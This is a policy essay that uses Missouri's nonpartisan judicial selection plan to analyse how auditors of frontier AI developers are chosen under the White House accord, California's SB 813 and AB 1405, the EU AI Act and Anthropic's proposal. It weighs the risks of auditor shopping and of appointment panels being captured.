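# The Missouri Plan as a Model for Choosing AI Safety Auditors, and How Appointment Panels Can Be Captured

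## The problem of choosing an auditor, and the Missouri Plan in outline

The Missouri Plan is a way of choosing judges that voters in the US state of Missouri adopted in 1940. A commission screens the applicants for a vacant judgeship and sends a short list of names to the governor, who must appoint someone on it. Some time later, voters decide whether the judge stays. The plan is designed so that someone who has to judge a powerful party does not owe the post to that party. A judge who got the seat from a political boss will find it hard to rule against the boss's friends.

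Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now present the same difficulty. Governments, customers and insurers want outsiders to check whether these companies' systems are safe, but the companies usually choose the outsiders themselves. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

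### What an AI safety audit is

An AI safety audit is a check of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices by an outsider with access to information the public doesn't have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two activities. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring the company's systems and conduct against a standard, such as a regulation, industry best practice or the company's own safety policy. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most outside testers today lack this access and use the same product as any customer.

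Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: misuse by criminals or hostile states; unintended behaviour by the system, such as deleting critical files; theft or sabotage of models and data; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The audit also has to cover the company as well as its product, because a developer can run a dangerous model internally without releasing it, or protect a well-behaved model with poor security, and tests of the public product would miss both. So an auditor may need the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour), a version of the model without its safety guardrails, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff.

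How far anyone should trust an audit depends on how much of this the auditor gets. The paper grades audits on four assurance levels. At the first, which its authors regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but in their view nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels. They count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among the earliest audits at the first level. METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. For now, audits depend a good deal on the auditor's readiness to doubt what the company says, which makes the choice of auditor matter more.

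### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Auditors of frontier AI have wide discretion. Assessors disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and how much risk is acceptable, and Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria for passing or failing a model are often implicit. Suppose three auditors would each give an honest reading of the same evidence, one severe, one moderate and one mild. A company that knows their records can hire the mild one. The public then gets a milder report than the other two would have written, even though nobody lied or paid for a false finding.

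Outsiders can rarely catch this because the contract that the developer and evaluator negotiate is usually confidential, including its terms on scope, access and publication. Sometimes the developer does not even name the evaluator.

The company still has influence over the auditor after the work begins. An auditor who hopes to see the next model, or to win next year's contract, has a reason to soften a conclusion, even if the fee does not depend on the findings. Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which the companies' auditors failed to prevent, as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. This limit would be hard to keep in frontier AI because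 there are so few developers. An auditor that worked only for the six companies mentioned above, at equal fees, would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each.

There is still a case for letting companies choose their own auditors. Auditors depend on their reputations, and a certificate from one known for leniency should be worth little to an insurer or a government buyer. But this works only if insurers and buyers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, and confidential contracts hide much of the evidence they would use. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms as a defence against auditor shopping. These would stop a company from bargaining over access or publication, but the company would still choose the auditor.

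If the company doesn't choose its own auditor, someone else must. An auditor named by a governor or a minister owes the post to a politician, who may have reasons to favor one developer over another. The Missouri Plan is relevant because it divides the choice among several parties.

No published proposal applies the plan to AI auditors, so this comparison draws on two separate literatures. The nearest proposals concern who supervises auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Developers would opt in, and in return the law would shield them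 from liability when customers misuse their models. Authorising a pool of certifiers does not settle which of them audits a particular company, and whether a company can shop for its auditor depends on how that choice is made.

### The plan in four steps

When a seat becomes vacant, the nominating commission, made up of lawyers, lay citizens and a senior judge, invites applications. Missouri Courts' *1940 ~ Voters adopt Missouri Nonpartisan Court Plan*, the judiciary's own history, adds that the commission encourages the public to suggest good candidates and holds public interviews with the applicants it thinks worth seeing.

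The commissioners then meet in private and agree on a shortlist of three. They publish the three names along with the applications, so outsiders can judge the finalists.

The shortlist goes to the governor, who normally interviews all three candidates and has 60 days to appoint one. The governor cannot ask for another list. If the governor does not choose in time, the commission appoints one of the three.

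The last step is a retention vote, held at the first general election after the judge has served at least a year. The judge's name appears on a separate ballot with no party label or opponent, and voters answer yes or no on whether to keep the judge. According to Missouri Courts' *Nonpartisan Court Plan*, a committee of lawyers and non-lawyers rates the judges beforehand, partly from surveys of lawyers and jurors who have dealt with them. A judge who wins a majority serves a full term, twelve years on the Supreme Court and the court of appeals, and then has another retention vote. If the judge loses, the seat becomes vacant and the commission starts over.

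No one in this process controls the whole choice. The commission can exclude candidates but ordinarily cannot appoint one, and the governor appoints but cannot choose a friend who is not on the commission's list. Voters can remove a judge, but a group that campaigns for the removal has no say over the replacement. This last limit matters for auditors because a developer would gain less from removing a strict auditor if it could not pick the successor.

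The Missouri Plan does not set out which judge hears which case or who pays the judge. Courts settle these questions by other rules, but the equivalent questions are pressing for auditors. A judge draws a public salary and does not depend on the litigants for the next case. Even if a perfectly neutral commission chose an auditor, that auditor might still live on one developer's fees.

### Pendergast, 1940 and the attempt at repeal

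Missouri had tried two other methods first. Under its 1820 constitution, the governor nominated judges and the state senate approved them. By the 1840s, many people thought that legislatures had too much power over the courts and were too close to special interests, and in 1850 the state switched to partisan elections. This ended the legislature's control over judges, but party machines eventually gained control over them instead.

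Tom Pendergast, the Democratic boss of Kansas City, ran the most notorious machine. It regularly defeated state Supreme Court justices who had ruled against its wishes, according to Sandler (2025), in *How states other than Wisconsin select their Supreme Court justices*. In St. Louis, ward bosses largely controlled the judicial elections, and voters elected a circuit judge who was a pharmacist with a law degree but had never worked as an attorney. Judges also spent so much time campaigning that cases piled up.

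The remedy came from the Progressive Era, a period of American reform in the early twentieth century. *How does your state select its judges?*, by Fitzpatrick and Ware, describes the era's aim as taking decisions out of politics and giving them to experts. Here the experts were lawyers, and their professional bodies, the bar associations, were the plan's main advocates. In Missouri, a statewide citizens' committee took up the idea. Most of its members were Republicans in a state that Democrats controlled, so they also had a partisan reason to want nonpartisan selection.

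The committee gathered signatures to put the plan on the ballot by initiative petition rather than through the legislature, and voters approved it in November 1940. Within 60 days the legislature had passed a resolution to repeal it. Party bosses who had used judgeships as patronage complained that the plan gave lawyers too much power, as Kohler (2026) recounts in *Frustrated by Losses in the Courts*. In 1942 voters rejected repeal by a wider margin than the plan had won in 1940, and the 1945 constitution kept the plan.

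The plan survived those first two years because it was in the state constitution, so the legislature could not remove it without the voters' approval. A law on choosing AI auditors would probably be an ordinary statute, without this protection from the people who lost influence because of it.

The complaint about lawyers had some merit, and people still make it now that the bosses are gone. It also applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. Lawyers have interests of their own as a profession, but they work on both sides of most disputes. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge an auditor, and Brundage and colleagues note that many of them own shares in the companies an auditor would examine.

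### Spread, and why the counts differ

No other state followed until 1958, when Kansas adopted the plan after a scandal of its own. Its governor had resigned a few days before his term ended, and the lieutenant governor who succeeded him promptly appointed him to the state supreme court. By Sandler's account, thirteen states switched from elections to commissions in the 1960s and 1970s. Utah was the last to switch, in 1985, and Rhode Island, which already appointed its judges, added a commission in 1994. Voters rejected the idea in Ohio in 1987 and in Nevada three times between 1972 and 2010.

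*Missouri Plan Celebrates 75 Years* (2015), from IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, reports that corruption or misconduct by individual judges prompted many states to adopt the plan. Safety regulation has a similar history. American law required approval of medicines before sale only after a drug called sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues collect this and similar cases in the hope that AI auditing can be established without a disaster first.

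Twelve states use the Missouri Plan today under a strict definition. Fitzpatrick and Ware reserve the name for states where the governor appoints from a commission's list and no elected body has to confirm the choice; they call a system with both a commission and confirmation a hybrid. An undated chart in IAALS's *Selection & Retention of State Judges* lists 21 states where a commission helps the governor fill the highest court, and nine of them require confirmation. The other twelve, which all hold retention votes, are Alaska, Arizona, Colorado, Florida, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wyoming. Kansas remains on the list because its voters rejected a proposal to abolish the commission in August 2026, by 378,629 votes to 239,017, according to *Kansas votes "NO" keeping current selection process of Supreme Court Justices* (Fierro, 2026).

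Wider definitions give larger numbers. Ballotpedia's *Assisted appointment of state court judges* treats confirmation as a detail, and in April 2024 it listed the same 21 states plus the District of Columbia. The Brennan Center's *Judicial Selection* (2015) found sixteen states where the governor appoints high-court judges who later face a retention vote, whether or not a commission is involved. In 2015, IAALS counted every state that used the method for at least some judges, at any level of court, and the total was two-thirds of the states.

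Sandler also counts a smaller number of states, eleven, based on who controls the commission. He excludes states where the governor appoints most of its members or may ignore its list, but keeps three that require confirmation. His figures imply that about four of the twelve strict Missouri Plan states fail his test. On paper, those four have every step of the plan, but the governor has too much influence over the first half of it. They are the closest judicial parallel to an auditor-selection commission controlled by the official it is meant to constrain.

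## Who chooses the auditors of AI labs today

Governments have begun to set conditions on how AI developers choose their auditors. In 2026 the White House obtained pledges from six companies, and California passed two laws about AI auditors. The European Union has its own rules on outside evaluators, and Anthropic has published a proposal. The same questions apply to each: who selects the auditor and from what pool, what test of independence the auditor must meet, who pays, and who can remove the auditor.

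### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that made four commitments but set no deadlines. The deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, Stan reports, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

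The pledges are voluntary. They set no date by which an auditor has to finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like a continuing role than a single report. If so, the company could end the contract while the auditor is still finding problems.

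Each company hires its own auditor and can choose anyone who meets the one condition in the published commitments, which is that the auditor be "external". That excludes the company's own staff, but not a firm that gets most of its income from the company or whose partners own the company's shares. The word "independent" in the statement describes the board committee, not the auditor. Nobody outside the company has a say in hiring or dismissing the auditor. The company presumably pays for the audit, since the commitments mention no other source of money.

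### The commission California nearly created

California came closer to the Missouri Plan with its bill SB 813. The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists keep client records and became an AI bill a month later. *SB 813* (2026), an entry in the news organisation CalMatters' legislation database, shows each version with the changes marked.

The first AI version let the state Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Designations lasted three years, after which an organisation had to reapply. The Attorney General could revoke a designation sooner if the organisation lost its independence from the AI industry, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. Developers of certified models would have had some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage, much like the bargain Ball proposed.

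In January 2026 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, dropped that protection and replaced the Attorney General with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. At first the commission was to designate the approved assessors, which the bill now called independent verification organisations (IVOs). By June the commission was to write the audit standards and approval criteria, and a state agency would designate the IVOs.

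The commission was to have seven members, who would serve four-year terms and could be reappointed. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists the seats in the 16 June text and the amendments that followed from the hearing.

| Seat | Who fills it, June text | Who fills it, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
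| Business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
| Academic who has researched AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers' interests | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accountancy | President of the state Board of Accountancy, or a designee | Governor |
| Attorney General, or a designee | By office | By office |

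Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, prompted the change by asking for the legislature to appoint a meaningful share of the members, so that no single branch of government would have undue influence. McNerney gave the legislature two seats, but the same amendments let the governor fill the accountancy seat, which had been reserved for the head of an existing board. The governor's share therefore fell only from five seats to four, still a majority. Sandler's count of states with merit selection leaves out those where the governor appoints most of the commission, and California's body would have failed that test in both versions.

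Companies that might buy audits and the profession that might sell them would have held three of the commission's seven seats, and the governor would have filled all three. Two were for businesses that develop or deploy AI, a category that would include both OpenAI and a bank with a chatbot. The third was for an accountant, who under the July text had to represent the accounting and auditing profession and have experience providing assurance on AI or other technology.

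The California Chamber of Commerce objected on different grounds, arguing that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for medicine, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It said established standards bodies convene thousands of specialists over many years to do this work. The objection is strong against a commission that writes technical standards, but weaker against one that only chooses people. A judicial nominating commission, for example, has to recognise a good judge but doesn't have to write the law.

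Standards would also have been expensive. The Assembly's appropriations committee estimated, in an analysis reproduced by CalMatters, that the continuing costs would probably be tens of millions of dollars, partly because the commission would have had to hire AI experts to turn advice into standards.

Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission from the bill. Six days later, both houses passed the amended bill, by 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

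### What California enacted instead

The signed law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the Government Operations Agency in charge of designating IVOs. By 1 January 2028 the agency must develop application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending designations. The governor appoints the head of the agency, so Encode's worry about a single branch applies more to the law than it did to the draft. The law also drops the commission, including the two seats that the legislature gained in July.

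The agency must convene working groups to advise on standards and criteria. Their members must include outside AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the groups have no vote on who becomes an IVO.

The test of independence changed in the last week of drafting. The text of 24 August defined an IVO as an organisation without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party it assesses. Read strictly, this might have ruled out an assessor that depended on one developer's fees for its income. Two days later, amendments removed the word "financial". Under the signed law, the agency is to consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement. The law expressly allows the IVO to take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

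A ban on tying an auditor's pay to its findings stops a developer from buying a particular finding, but the developer can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

The law also covers a narrower kind of independence than the 2025 version. Under that version, the Attorney General would have weighed an applicant's independence from the AI industry, whereas the signed law refers to independence from the company under assessment and its affiliates. An organisation funded by one developer could therefore qualify to assess a rival, unless the agency treats the funding as a conflict of interest.

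The agency's procedures for removing an IVO must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other failings. Each IVO must also report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. But designations no longer have the three-year limit that was in the 2025 version. They last until someone finds a reason to end them, so there is no regular review of whether an IVO deserves to continue. Under the Missouri Plan, judges face regular retention votes even if nobody has accused them of anything.

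The agency decides who may call itself an IVO, but not which IVO examines which company or whether a company is assessed at all. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, and the law states that no developer has to engage an IVO. The law offers a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit under an identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive.

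### The register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, only a registered auditor may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state AI law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

To get onto the register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations, the laws it audits under and a description of its methods. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law does not require the agency to test an applicant's competence first. Unlike IVO designation, which requires the state to judge an applicant's expertise, registration mostly lets the public see who is in the business.

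The controls are rules of conduct that apply afterwards. A registered auditor may not audit a company with which it has a financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably impair its objectivity, although reasonable payment for the audit does not count. It may not review its own work. Its staff may not look for a job with the company during the audit, and anyone who had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit in the previous twelve months may not take part.

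An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for twelve months after the audit. The final law ends the ban when the audit ends, so an auditor can go to work for the developer immediately afterward. The hope of a job offer could influence the audit even if no one mentions it.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency may investigate. It can remove an auditor from the register after giving written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the law's independence rules. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the law, the Board of Accountancy investigates.

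The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the law does not require either to publish it. Buyers and insurers who want to tell strict auditors from lenient ones can see each auditor's accreditations and methods on the register, but not its findings.

California had considered several requirements for independent audits of AI systems but had enacted none when the legislature passed AB 1405. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and would have sent the results to the Attorney General. The enacted law has no such requirement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the two new laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are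 required or expected.

### Who supported and opposed the California laws

Anthropic supported both bills, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. In its statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI said it preferred federal assessments with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications and security. It acknowledged that it had previously declined to endorse some of the four California bills it was now backing, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, sponsored SB 813 and supported AB 1405.

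The main opponents were trade associations. The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills throughout, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed AB 1405. The Alliance called a state scheme for IVOs premature and wanted California to build on national and international accreditation. It also feared that, because the law mentioned audits in civil litigation, companies would be expected to have an audit that was meant to be voluntary.

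The Alliance also argued that SB 813 lacked adequate safeguards for the competence and credibility of the IVOs the state would designate. Although the Alliance opposed the scheme altogether, this criticism is fair, because SB 813 leaves nearly every criterion for an agency to work out by 2028.

The developers gave up little by supporting the California laws, because neither law requires them to hire an auditor. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for mandatory assessment at the federal level, so the lack of a requirement probably doesn't fully explain their support. Neither law stops developers from choosing their own auditors, and the federal proposals discussed below would mostly leave that choice with them too.

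### Compulsory audits with a free choice of auditor

In May 2026, Illinois's legislature went further than California's by passing SB 315, which requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain an outside auditor every year. The developer still picks the auditor, but must give it access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The bill also imposes strong disclosure duties. The auditor's report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, state officials can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

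The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026, has a fuller system for selecting auditors. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal testing centre would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, receive their findings and revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Every large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year.

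The draft would create a screened pool of auditors and a way to remove bad ones, but the company under audit would choose its auditor from that pool. This would be like letting a defendant choose the judge from a nominating commission's list.

The size of the pool also matters, because a shortlist of three gives the governor little room to find a favourite. A licence or register sets a minimum standard but doesn't limit the number of auditors, so a developer can look for the most lenient one who qualifies. Stricter licensing would raise the standard and leave fewer auditors to choose from, but the developer could still choose among them.

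### The European Union's two routes

In the EU, the European Commission can choose who evaluates a general-purpose AI model, and the developer has no part in the choice. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not settle whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 92, the Commission may appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf, including experts from a scientific panel whose members it also selects.

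Article 68 requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, including competitors of the company under examination. Members also publicly declare their interests, and experts from outside the panel must meet the same criteria. The European Commission's 2025 rules for the panel allow up to 60 members, on renewable two-year terms.

The European system is closer to how courts work than anything in the American regimes, but the European Commission combines roles that Missouri separates. It screens the candidates, appoints them to the panel, picks who will carry out an evaluation and decides whether to renew their terms. A developer would find it hard to capture the process by choosing its own examiner, but an official with a reason to go easy on one company, or hard on another, would meet fewer obstacles.

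The AI Office's power is also meant for particular cases. For routine testing, the EU relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have their most capable models tested by qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as by their own staff. Each company finds and appoints its own evaluators. Under the code, evaluators should have relevant expertise and sound information security, and should promise to protect confidential information.

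A signatory can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched and failed to find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty in its own risk assessment. This exception may be needed while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company that does not want outside evaluators can make little effort to find them.

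### Anthropic's framework

In 2024 Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it too early to fix the standards. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and called for a qualified third party to carry out compulsory tests on models above a certain threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other risks. A government could block the release of a model that failed.

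The framework that Anthropic published alongside his essay covers independent evaluation, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes that part at length. Within six months of a law's enactment, each developer it covered would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and the individuals involved would have to be free of major conflicts of interest.

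The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and be able to question the developer. It would then publish a review of the report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the main conclusions. The evaluator would have to keep trade and security secrets, but the developer generally could not restrict what else the evaluator published, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

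Publishing the reviews would make leniency easier to detect, although the developer would still choose the evaluator. If an evaluator accepts a thin risk report that others would have criticised, outsiders can read the review and compare it with reviews of other developers. The proposal is stronger in this respect than AB 1405, under which the findings go to the company.

Anthropic suggests that government should fund evaluators, or arrange a common pool of money, so that they do not depend financially on any one developer. This is a less usual position for a company that would be buying the service. Anthropic also proposes published standards for evaluators and support for new organisations that want to enter the field, and suggests that government explore a licensing system.

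The framework's licensing and funding proposals are much less definite than the rest. It sets a deadline for engaging an evaluator, but only suggests exploring licensing and leaves open which of two forms the funding would take. It also has no procedure for removing an evaluator, although a licensing body could presumably withdraw a licence. If a legislature enacted the duty to engage an evaluator and left the funding for later, developers would choose their evaluators and pay them directly, as they do now.

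### The regimes beside the Missouri Plan

In the table below, the first four columns after the name follow the plan's steps, and the last covers pay. "Presumably" marks an inference from the fact that a company does the hiring.

| Regime | Who screens candidates | What list results | Who makes the final choice | Who can end the appointment | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri Plan, for judges | Nominating commission | Shortlist of three | Governor, from the shortlist | Voters | The public |
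| White House accord | The company | None | The company | The company | Presumably the company |
| SB 813, July 2026 draft | State agency, using the commission's criteria | All designated IVOs | The company, if it wants an assessment | The state, under the commission's procedures | No rule |
| SB 813, as signed | Government Operations Agency | All designated IVOs | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company can change IVO; the agency can end a designation | The company may, at market rates |
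| AB 1405 | No test of competence before registration | Public register | The company | The company can change auditor; the agency can strike one off | The company may, if the pay is reasonable |
| EU code of practice | The company, using the code's criteria | None | The company | The company | Presumably the company |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | Scientific panel of up to 60, or outside experts | European Commission | European Commission | No rule in Article 92 |
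| Anthropic's framework | Possibly a licensing body | Possibly a pool of licensed evaluators | The company | No procedure | Government or a common pool, as a proposal |

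## The nominating commission: its seats, who fills them and for how long

Missouri's Appellate Judicial Commission draws up the shortlists for the state's Supreme Court and court of appeals. It has seven members, the same number California's draft AI commission would have had, but the governor chooses only three of them. Lawyers elect another three, and a judge holds the last seat.

### Missouri's seven seats

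Under Article V, section 25(d) of the Missouri Constitution, the lawyers in each of the state's three appeals districts elect a fellow lawyer to the commission. The governor appoints one non-lawyer citizen from each district, and the Supreme Court judges choose one of their own. Trial courts under the plan have smaller commissions, each with two lawyers, two citizens and a senior appeals judge.

Members are reimbursed for expenses but receive no pay. Only the judge may hold public office, and nobody on the commission may hold an official position in a political party. Party members and donors are still eligible, so a governor can appoint a loyal supporter. The commission needs four votes, a majority of its members, to act, so neither the governor's three appointees nor the three lawyers can decide anything without at least one other member's vote.

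The commissioners elect their own chair. The court has long sent its chief justice, who chairs the commission for two years and then hands over both jobs. Stith and Root argue in *The Missouri Nonpartisan Court Plan* (2009) that a judge knows what the work demands and what experience the court lacks. They think two years is too short for one judge to dominate colleagues who already know each other. Laura Denvir Stith had a stake in the argument, since she was Missouri's chief justice until June 2009. Jeremy Root was her former law clerk.

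A lawyer who wants one of the elected seats needs signatures from twenty other lawyers in the district. Court clerks run the vote, and every lawyer licensed in Missouri must belong to the state bar, so it is clear who can take part. Turnout can be very low, though. Missouri Courts' *Clerk announces results of Southern District Appellate Judicial Commission election* (2025) lists 253 votes for the winner and one vote each for eight other people. The winner received a six-year term on the commission that screens candidates for the state's highest court.

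### How many seats one governor can fill

The lawyers and citizens serve six-year terms. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1972) stagger the terms so that one ends every year on 31 December, a lawyer's in odd years and a citizen's in even years. Governors take office in January of an odd year, just after their predecessor has had the chance to fill a citizen's seat. A new governor waits almost two years for the first citizen's seat to open and gets the second at the end of the fourth year.

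A governor who controls *g* seats with evenly staggered terms of *T* years fills *g* × *t*/*T* of them in *t* years in office, up to a maximum of *g*. In Missouri, a governor fills 3 × 4/6, or two, seats in four years. A governor who serves eight years fills all three, the last of them at the end of the sixth year. Three seats are one short of a majority on the seven-member commission.

This calculation assumes that the outgoing governor fills the last vacancy on time. When Missouri Courts listed the commissioners in the second half of 2025, the term of the citizen from the eastern district had ended in December 2024. If that seat was still due for an appointment, the new governor could fill it along with those due in 2026 and 2028, and so appoint all three citizens in a single term. Staggered terms limit how quickly a new governor can replace the citizen members, which also prolongs the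 previous governor's influence. All three citizens on the list were appointees of Michael Parson, who had left office in January 2025.

Governors also appoint the judges, so the judge's seat may not be a check on the governor. Stith and Root think a chief justice will rarely serve alongside the governor who appointed them, since judges usually wait seven to ten years for the job. But they also mention that John Ashcroft, who won the governorship in 1984 and 1988, had at one point appointed the whole court. By the end of 1990 he would normally have filled all three citizens' seats as well, so late in his second term he had probably appointed four of the seven commissioners. He had to choose the judges from earlier commissions' shortlists, which limited what he could do with this majority. Even so, the division of seats prevents a governor from appointing most of the commission only if that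 governor hasn't also appointed the whole court.

### Control by lawyers, by the governor or by neither

Kansas gives lawyers a majority of the seats. Under the *Constitution of the State of Kansas*, the lawyers in each congressional district elect one of their own, the governor appoints one non-lawyer from each district, and lawyers across the state elect one of their own as chair. With four districts, that makes five lawyers and four non-lawyers, and the lawyers would keep their majority of one if the number of districts changed.

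Kansas commissioners can serve up to two staggered four-year terms, according to Ballotpedia's *Kansas Supreme Court Nominating Commission*. By the rule above, a governor gradually fills all four citizens' seats over one term. Frances Graves, a citizen member, recalled in News From The States in July 2026 that when she joined, an earlier governor, Sam Brownback, had appointed the other three citizens.

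Ballotpedia sorts commissions into three types. In a bar-controlled commission, lawyers elect the majority of members. In a governor-controlled one, the governor appoints the majority or can refuse the commission's list. The rest are hybrids, in which neither side has a majority. In June 2021, 23 state supreme courts used a commission, and Ballotpedia classed one as bar-controlled, ten as governor-controlled and twelve as hybrids.

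The hybrids vary in how many members the bar chooses. Ware (2007), in *Selection to the Kansas Supreme Court*, found eight states, including Missouri, where the bar chose one member short of a majority. In New York the bar chose nobody, and the governor, the chief judge and the leaders of the legislature each appointed a third of the members. The table shows four commissions, with figures for New York and Colorado from Ware's surveys of 2007 and 2009.

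| State | Members | Elected by lawyers | Appointed by the governor | Chosen by others | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 9 | 5 | 4 | None | Bar-controlled |
| Missouri | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 judge, by the Supreme Court | Hybrid |
| New York | 12 | None | 4 | 4 by the chief judge, 4 by legislative leaders | Hybrid |
| Colorado | 15 | None | 8 | 7 by the governor, attorney general and chief justice together | Governor-controlled |

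The citizens' seats are more partisan than the name suggests. Ware found that Kansas governors put 22 people on the commission between 1987 and 2007, and all 22 belonged to the appointing governor's party. The ban on holding party office did not prevent this. The public seats on an AI commission would probably also go to the governor's supporters, unless someone else filled them.

### The argument over the lawyers' seats

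Stephen Ware, a law professor at the University of Kansas, objects to giving lawyers this power at all. In *The Missouri plan in national perspective*, he asks where else in American government members of one occupation have more legal power than other citizens to choose public officials. A state senate that confirms judges at least answers to the voters and can keep rejecting nominees until it gets one it likes, whereas a Missouri governor can choose only from the commission's three nominees. In 2012 testimony to the Kansas Legislature, Ware pointed out that 2.9 million Kansans had no vote in the lawyers' elections.

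Ware accepts that lawyers are good at recognising other skilled lawyers, but he doubts that every lawyer on a commission sets personal politics aside. He also regards the bar as an interest group like any other, with a record of lobbying for rules that protect its members' incomes.

Stith and Root reply that the critics leave out the voters, whose retention vote makes a new judge's first year or two a kind of probation. They add that the commission's lawyers represent their colleagues in each district rather than the bar's leadership. Lawyers who sue companies and lawyers who defend them compete for the seats, and over the years each side has won a fair share. Research on commissions elsewhere found that lay members did not feel dominated by the lawyers. Stith and Root also note that Missouri's boards governing accountants, dentists and engineers have only one lay member each.

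The appeal to the voters is weak, since Missouri voters have never removed an appellate judge under the plan. The comparison with dentists is not very close either, because a licensing board decides who may practise a trade, while a judicial commission helps decide who will exercise the state's power over everyone else. The rivalry among lawyers is a better answer. A bar that includes lawyers for both sides of most lawsuits will find it hard to agree on a candidate who favors one side, and in Missouri it would need a fourth vote even if it did agree. The bar would not need an extra vote in Kansas, so Ware's objection has more force there.

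Ware's own figures count against one version of the complaint, that lawyers tilt the process to the left. He could identify the party of twenty lawyer commissioners in Kansas, and thirteen were Republicans, which is close to the balance between the two parties in the Kansas electorate at the time. The figures don't show whether the lawyers favored their own profession. The next section covers the separate question of how the candidates they nominate lean politically.

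The alternative Fierro describes in the Kansas vote of August 2026 was electing the justices, not a commission with fewer lawyers, so the vote does not test Ware's objection.

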